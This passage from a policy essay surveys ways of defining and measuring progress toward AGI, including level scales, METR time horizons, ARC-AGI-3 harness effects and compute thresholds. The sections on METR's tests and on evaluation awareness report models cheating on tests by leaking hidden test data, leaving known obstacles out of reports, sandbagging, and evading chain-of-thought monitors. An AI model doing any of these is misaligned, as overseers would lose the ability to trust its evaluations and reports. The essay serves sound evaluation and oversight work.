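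Feng and colleagues say Morris and colleagues' principles inspired them, but they use three levels and a checklist instead of percentiles. Embryonic AGI matches or beats people on particular benchmarks. Superhuman AGI can fully replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention. Feng and colleagues thought very few systems had achieved this outside specialised domains such as Go. Ultimate AGI can improve itself without human help, given only a goal, even a vague one. They concede that this level may be unattainable.

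In transport, for example, a car at the embryonic level still needs its driver in an emergency. At the superhuman level, the driver has nothing to do, and a traffic system connects all the vehicles on the road. At the ultimate level, central planning coordinates traffic across a city or even the world, and clears the way for emergency vehicles.

Each level keeps the criteria of the one before and adds these:

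| Category | Embryonic | Superhuman adds | Ultimate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Surpasses people in specific domains | Surpasses people in real-world scenarios | Evolves without human intervention |
| Internal (thinking) | None | Adapts to new situations with minimal help; generalises knowledge across domains | Shows creativity and innovation; makes complex decisions |
| Interface | None | Collaborates seamlessly with people and other AI; learns to create new tools | Keeps improving through self-learning; shows empathy, emotional and social intelligence |
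| System | Runs stably and fast for many users | Uses data, power and computing efficiently | Supports automatic learning, adjustment, collaboration and deployment |
| Alignment | Accurately follows instructions | Accurately follows a given user's preferences | Aligns strongly with the values and goals of both users and society |

The checklist covers more than the DeepMind scale, but it is harder to apply. Feng and colleagues give no test for "seamlessly" or "strongly". Their description of superhuman AGI also mentions creativity and complex decision-making, while their checklist reserves both for the ultimate level. These problems matter little if the definitions serve as high-level theoretical guidelines, which is how Feng and colleagues present them. But if the definitions were used as a rule, two assessors could read the same paper and disagree about whether a system had passed a threshold.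 The term "superhuman" could also cause confusion, because Feng and colleagues use it for systems that replace people in practice, while the DeepMind scale uses it for systems that outperform every human.

The alignment row raises the standard of safety along with the standard of ability, which is roughly what supporters of staged development want. But because alignment is part of each level's description, a system that can improve itself without help and has goals its developers never intended would not count as ultimate AGI. A law that applied only to ultimate AGI would then miss the case that most needs regulation. It would be safer to grade ability first and then require a matching standard of alignment before the developer could proceed.

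The middle standard also looks too low. A system that accurately follows a given user's preferences would do so even if the user wanted to hurt somebody, and systems at this level can already replace people in real-world work. Feng and colleagues ask for alignment with society's values only at the next level.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues count a system as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To score this, they adapt Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and defined ten domains from the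 rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
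| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

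Anyone can grade a system by hand with these tasks and publish their own estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues advise rewording the questions or using similar ones to catch models trained on the original questions. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by some of the same researchers, explains that a precise definition gives people with different forecasts a starting point for comparing them.

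The individual rows are more informative than the total. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and neither earned any of the 4 points available for avoiding false statements when recalling facts.

The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 20 points and the other domains shrank in proportion, GPT-5 would fall from 57 to about 51. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores instead of adding them, would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other choices could be reasonable. They warn that a model could score 90% and still be severely limited because it had no long-term memory storage, so they recommend publishing the full profile. That is good advice for researchers, but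 a legislator who wanted to write one number into law would still have to decide how much a missing ability should count.

### Profiles in place of levels

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) takes up the main question that *Levels of AGI* left open in 2023, which is what a test of generality should cover. Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers. The 2026 paper names ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

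Burnell and colleagues propose three steps. First, evaluators test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private and having an independent party audit the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile with ten entries and no overall level.

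This sample is a more concrete standard than "skilled adults" or "a well-educated adult" because a research team could recruit it. It is probably also easier to beat in specialised work, where most people in a representative sample have no training. Across all ten faculties, though, the standard is demanding. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on every one (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024). They are related, so the true share would be higher, but still a minority.

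Tools complicate comparisons between AI systems and people. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues would still grade the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They would give the human participants the same tools.

Much of the measurement their framework calls for has yet to be done. They found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The framework also leaves out propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do, so even a perfect profile would not show whether a system was safe. They say that people deciding whether to deploy a system will need to study its propensities separately.

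### How the scales compare

In 2024 OpenAI described a simpler scale with five stages: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. The scale grades systems by the kind of work they can do and mixes ability with autonomy, which the DeepMind researchers had deliberately separated.

| Scale | What it grades | Human baseline | Duty attached to a level |
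|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Performance and generality, with autonomy on a separate scale | Adults with the relevant skill | None, but each level has associated risks |
| Feng and colleagues | A checklist of abilities, efficiency and alignment | People in general, no defined sample | None, but alignment is among the criteria |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains, added into one score | A well-educated adult | None |
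| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties, reported separately | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | None |
| OpenAI's five stages | The kind of work a system can do | No defined sample | None |

None of these scales requires a developer to act on reaching a level. A research tool doesn't need such a requirement, but anyone who wants to use a scale as a gate on further development has to add one, and that changes how people treat the definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly signed an agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject profit as a measure because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The figure presumably made sense to two companies dividing up commercial rights, but it has no obvious connection to safety.

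Aguilera Briones therefore recommends checking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. Three of the five scales in the table come from companies whose own systems they would rate. A government would therefore have reason to hesitate before adopting any of the three as a public standard, though this doesn't make them wrong, and the two DeepMind papers are careful work.

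### Are general levels the wrong trigger?

Critics argue that general levels have a more basic problem than loose wording, because the dangers that would justify stopping development come from particular abilities, which may not develop at the same pace as general ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues supply some of the best evidence for this, even though they designed one of the scales. They list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. These include "pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a dangerous new pathogen, "cyberwarfare AI", which could carry out sophisticated campaigns against power grids or banks, and "recursive AI", which could run all of AI research without people. A system with full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning but none in anything else would score 40, well below GPT-5, and the score would not measure whether it could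 design a virus.

Morris and colleagues also argue that the order in which a system gains skills matters. For example, a system that becomes expert in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) objects to the concept of AGI itself, arguing that it aggravates six problems. People who use the term assume they share a goal. Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment can refute. Value judgments pass for technical ones. Money or luck, rather than merit, decides which goals researchers pursue. The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for. And the process of choosing goals excludes many of the communities and disciplines it affects. The paper proposes replacing the single goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider range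 of people.

They consider levels as a possible answer, and credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also accept that a standard like the one for driving automation could be explicit about which risks it addresses. But they doubt that better definitions are enough, because people want AGI as a goal largely for its unifying vision, and the word is now so hyped that careful definitions may not help.

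They criticize AGI as a research goal, and a government could measure progress toward AGI without wanting to reach it. In practice, though, measuring progress toward AGI is hard to separate from pursuing it. Morris and colleagues call an AGI benchmark "a valuable north-star goal" for researchers. Published levels can become targets, and the first company to reach a new level will probably advertise it.

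Narayanan and Kapoor object that reaching AGI would not be an event anyone could act on. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded and had immediate effects. They expect AGI to have no clear moment of arrival and no sudden impact. They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fatal flaw in each. Definitions based on impact describe the state of the world, so nobody can apply them until AI has spread through the economy. Definitions based on humanlike internal workings rely on things that researchers struggle to observe. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful. They add that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that some near-future system is AGI.

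That incentive would weaken, and might reverse, if the declaration brought legal duties. Either way, the developer's own verdict would be weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about benchmarks also applies more widely than they take it, because a developer can train a model to do well on a narrow safety test too. Testing for a specific danger makes the question clearer, but developers would still be tempted to game the test.

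### Levels for planning, thresholds for duties

Defenders of general levels can accept most of this and use the levels only to help governments and developers plan. Duties would take effect when a system reached a specific threshold, such as a measured ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Morris and colleagues suggested that an AGI benchmark could include tests for the dangerous abilities covered by Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which had just been published. This would connect points on their scale to specific risks and safeguards. They leaned toward including these abilities because most also have good uses, but they recognized that a public test could help malicious developers improve them. Burnell and colleagues want cognitive tests to explain failures and guide improvements, and tests of the actual use case to inform decisions about deployment.

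Moving up a general level might still trigger a light requirement, such as a review of whether the existing danger tests remain adequate. A system that becomes competent in many more fields could cause harms that nobody anticipated, and a list of thresholds would not cover them. A false alarm would take some staff time to review, whereas one at a gate could block a product.

Long-term memory storage is one general ability worth watching for this reason. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. A later model that could keep learning after its release might acquire a dangerous skill it didn't have when tested, so a single test before release would no longer be enough. Morris and colleagues also expect that the ability to learn new skills could speed up progress to the next level.

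This reply is a large concession, because if only specific thresholds can stop development, a developer could reach every general level without pausing, provided that it stayed below the thresholds or had the required protections in place. Nobody has yet shown that a rise in general level gives useful warning of dangerous abilities. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish how their ten faculties relate even to ordinary real-world performance. Until they do, it is reasonable to let a general level prompt more testing, but the case for letting it decide whether development stops is weak.

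## Measuring where current systems stand

A status-quo evaluation tests existing systems. The evaluator chooses tasks, measures how well people do them, brings out the model's full ability, and scores its attempts. The evaluator then states how uncertain the score is, allows for later improvements to the same model, and asks outsiders to repeat the work. A single choice about scoring can change the result more than twentyfold, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

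### Tasks and human baselines

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes skilled people) that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

The choice of tasks limits what the score can show. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic, and METR itself has listed several ways they differ from real work. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. The model never has to work with other agents or compete against them, and few tasks penalize mistakes. A model's horizon is therefore probably shorter on real projects than on the test. Burnell and colleagues recommend using tasks in several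 formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability.

Evaluators then need people to do the same tasks. ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes tests of general intelligence, recruited about 500 members of the public for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each game level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it. This leaves out everyone who gave up, so it probably overstates human performance somewhat.

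Witkin complains that METR's baseline comes from a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. The same model could therefore have a ten-hour horizon when measured against generally skilled programmers and a one-hour horizon when measured against experts.

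### From full ability to a score

Testers also need to elicit what a model can do, because it may fail a task it could do by refusing or by running out of room for its notes. OpenAI therefore gave METR both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the finished one, along with access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

To turn successes and failures into a time horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

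p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and k is 1. The model completes half of eight-hour tasks, but to reach 80% success the tasks have to be only two hours long. Someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised may care about the two hours, while someone worried about an attacker who can try many times may care more about the eight, or about even longer tasks that the model completes only occasionally.

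Burnell and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty in a score. The tasks may be poor, they may measure something other than the intended ability, and the same model can give very different answers when it repeats a task. A single number doesn't show this uncertainty. METR's best estimate of the 50% horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, was 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

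The evaluator also has to allow for changes the developer will make to the model later. METR had already judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to let AI automate AI research or copy itself beyond human control. To check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental development, METR looked for changes in the model's design, training incentives and available tools, and found none that mattered for these risks. This approach lets developers make minor updates without restarting the evaluation each time, though small changes can add up to a large one.

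Finally, outsiders should be able to repeat the work. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and labels the test conditions for its results. METR had less freedom to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says it changed no conclusions because of these restrictions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

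METR had much deeper access at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but he defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the data. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's conclusions.

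### How often to test

Test results become outdated as developers improve a model, so a staged scheme has to limit how far the model can advance between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set this limit in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same ability without better training methods. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

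Suppose a model barely avoids triggering the warning. The next test comes after a fourfold increase at the latest, which leaves a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) before the danger point. Training can continue within that margin while evaluators finish their work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the fourfold interval would last about seven months and the remaining margin would last about two months. If progress became twice as fast, both periods would halve, and evaluators who needed six weeks would finish too late. The calculation assumes that danger rises smoothly with effective compute, which is doubtful if abilities appear suddenly.

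Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published risk reports. Its current threshold for AI research, as Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is the point where AI speeds up the company's research "enough to make two years of progress in one". By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

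Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its models had not reached the early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR published its review on 5 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites an estimate that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have doubled in the almost four months between 15 July and the review's publication.

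Calendar dates alone are a poor way to schedule tests. A developer should also test after a set rise in compute or benchmark scores, after adding a powerful new tool, and before its staff first use a model internally. If progress speeds up, tests need to be more frequent, which leaves evaluators less time for each one when they need it most.

### Three time horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

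METR normally marks such attempts as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded them or counted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

How an evaluator counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 50% if the evaluator discards them. Depending on the rule, these tasks are beyond the model's 50% horizon, within it, or exactly at it. Discarding the cheats from GPT-5.6 Sol's results left METR with no data on several of its most informative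 long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

An evaluator can notice cheating by reading what the model did, especially when it succeeds unusually fast or opens files it has no reason to open. The first remedy is to fix the test and run it again. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so the evaluator should try clearer instructions. If cheating persists, it is best to publish all the estimates with the cheating rate, and to choose in advance which estimate will count.

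The standard rule of marking cheats as failures may be the wrong choice for a gate. It makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating, and finding a way into hidden files is itself a skill useful to a hacker. A developer that relied on 11.3 hours would be using the least cautious of the three figures.

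METR did not consider any of the measurements robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That was probably reasonable, but it relied on the developer's numbers and on the assumption that progress had not jumped, both of which an independent test is supposed to check.

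### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

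ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the model did better with no extra reasoning than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. This suggests that memory limited it more than reasoning did. The best score with the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard score.

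OpenAI had reported a similar problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were surprisingly low, but rose when the company let the model retain its reasoning and compress its history. The low scores had suggested a problem because the model was failing the early levels of simple games even though it had solved open problems in mathematics. An evaluator who sees a similar mismatch should suspect the set-up, watch where the attempts break down, and try the configuration that the developer itself would use.

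Models should be compared on the same harness. Many people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is more informative for safety decisions, as scores from tests with tools usually are.

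### Tests that models outgrow

Once a model scores 99.9% on a test, the test can no longer show whether the next model is better. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

METR's test has a similar problem. If the longest tasks take people about a day and a model completes most of them, the results roughly establish a lower limit for its time horizon but not an upper one. The upper limit then depends more on the shape of the curve than on the model's results. In an extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol's interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Evaluators can watch for scores bunched near the maximum and for intervals that extend far beyond the longest task. In April, Timothy B. Lee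 (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks before models can do all the existing ones. METR did so in an update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer ones, for which METR estimated how long people would need. Estimating saves a great deal of money, since having ten people do a month-long task would mean paying for ten months of skilled work, but it adds a new source of error. Faisal, citing The Information, says recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

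Models did much worse when success was harder to check. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people when scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are a valuable addition because the older ones were easy to score, which also made them the type developers can most easily train a model on. But open-ended tasks are harder to grade, since human judges disagree and cannot mark thousands of attempts.

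### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model can detect that it is probably being tested. This matters because the model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better during an alignment test than it would in ordinary use.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. The problem seems to be getting worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, which records more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger concludes that future versions will always know when they are in a test unless OpenAI changes course, which goes beyond the evidence.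 Awareness alone doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it does make any good test result less convincing.

The simplest way to notice that a model is aware of being tested is to read its reasoning. METR used another AI to do this with GPT-5 and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether METR's results might be misleading. Reading the reasoning fails if a model recognises a test without writing that down, or learns to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. METR welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

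Evaluators can also make tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of the model's real use inside the company. A large difference would be a warning sign. But METR points out that evaluators need deep access to internal systems to tell whether training has made a model more honest or merely better at avoiding detection. A sudden fall in visible misbehaviour could make METR more worried, it adds. A developer whose next model passes every alignment test would still have to explain why the improvement is real.

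### A worked placement

Feng and colleagues' scale is useful for assessing current systems because its higher levels depend on how much AI can do without people, and developers now publish figures on that. Different models lead in different fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Claude leads by 167 to 164. The placement below treats the strongest models as a group and credits them with anything one of them can do.

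**The superhuman level** requires AI to replace people fully in real-world work, and AI research is the best-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, coding agents at the company completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, so about two-thirds still failed or needed a person's help.

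Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same figures, adds OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The true improvement could therefore be larger or smaller than measured.

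Anthropic, which uses a different measure, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

Google's and OpenAI's models don't come close to replacing the companies' researchers. Naam calculates that the models can handle real research tasks with 80% success only up to about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. His figures depend on what staff chose to delegate, but they are good evidence that a long horizon on a benchmark doesn't mean a company can let the model work unsupervised for that long.

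**The ultimate level** requires a system that can improve itself without human help. OpenAI's researchers say people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training and safety staff said people came up with all of them, but one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

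Here is how the main criteria come out:

| Level | Criterion | Evidence in late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | Surpasses people in real-world scenarios | Agents fail at or need help with most longer research tasks | No |
| Superhuman | Adapts to new situations with minimal help | GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | In closed games; unclear elsewhere |
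| Superhuman | Learns to create new tools | In a harness that let it run code, the same model wrote its own maze solver and patrol tracker | Probably |
| Superhuman | Accurately follows a user's preferences | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated; GPT-6.2 Astra more often left known obstacles out of its reports | No |
| Ultimate | Evolves without human intervention | People still supply most key ideas | No |
| Ultimate | Shows creativity and innovation | New mathematical results, but no useful evaluation designs | Unclear |

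Overall, GPT-6.2 Astra best fits the embryonic level, with some superhuman abilities. Even that level may be too high for its alignment, since embryonic AGI is supposed to follow instructions accurately and a model that cheats does not. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same level. A scale that doesn't separate the two models is too coarse for deciding when a developer should stop scaling.

The definition of ultimate AGI could also miss the danger it seems designed to catch, because AI might double or quadruple the speed of research without meeting it if people continued to supply the key ideas. Anthropic's speed threshold would give an earlier warning, but the evidence on that threshold is also unclear. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building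 AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Most of these ranges include the threshold of two years' progress in one. The threshold counts only the acceleration caused by AI, which METR tentatively estimates is about 80% of the current acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The public evidence can't settle this while so much of METR's analysis is redacted. Anthropic could reduce disagreement by deciding in advance which benchmarks count, which models to include and how to separate AI's contribution from other causes.

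### Can a test show that an ability is absent?

A model that fails a test a hundred times may still be able to do the task. It may have been unlucky, the evaluators may have used a poor set-up, or it may have hidden what it can do. One success is enough to prove that it can do the task. Critics conclude that a test can justify stopping development but never continuing it.

Repeated tests deal best with bad luck. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

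| Failures without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits never reach zero, and small rates can matter. Someone who could make 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 0.1% rate may be acceptable if each attempt is expensive or easy to detect, but not if a model can try thousands of times overnight unnoticed.

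Error margins address a poor test set-up better than more attempts do, because every attempt with that set-up has the same weakness. A developer can set its warning threshold well below the dangerous level, as Anthropic did with its sixfold buffer, and use past surprises to decide how far below. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so a margin that allowed for only a 20% improvement would be hard to defend. Evaluators can also retest old models whenever someone discovers a better technique.

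Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for, because a capable model might hide its ability in every test. Reading the model's reasoning and training it directly on the task both make this less likely, but tests could still underestimate its ability by any amount.

Tests cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, but developers rarely need proof. Failure on much easier tasks can be enough evidence for the decision at hand. A model that cannot complete most day-long programming tasks is unlikely to be able to run an AI laboratory, even if testers have missed many of its abilities. METR's upper estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was under six hours, far short of what running a laboratory would require. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates ranged from five hours to several years, so the time horizon alone could no longer show that the model fell far short.

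## Choosing a measure that rival developers can share

A developer deciding alone when to stop scaling can use any mix of time horizons, benchmarks and internal records it trusts. Competitors that agree to stop at the same point need a measure that gives comparable results for all their models, or each will suspect the others of having passed that point. They also need the result before they have paid for a finished model that thieves could steal.

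The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the model's error when it predicts text (its prediction loss), and its score on a battery of tasks.

| Measure | When developers can read it | Comparison between companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Easy if everyone counts the same operations | Better methods give the same ability for less compute |
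| Prediction loss | Forecast before training, measured during it | Hard without common data and units | Misses gains from post-training |
| Task battery | Partly during training, fully only afterwards | Fair with the same tasks and harness | Models outgrow the tasks |

Task batteries directly measure abilities people care about, but they are the hardest of the three measures to interpret early in training. A half-trained model has had no post-training, so it may fail tasks that the finished model will complete easily.

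### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly chosen compute as their measure. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws use the threshold to determine who has to assess, document and report risks, and neither makes a developer stop training there.

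Developers can easily estimate training compute before training begins. Suppose a developer plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This total is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

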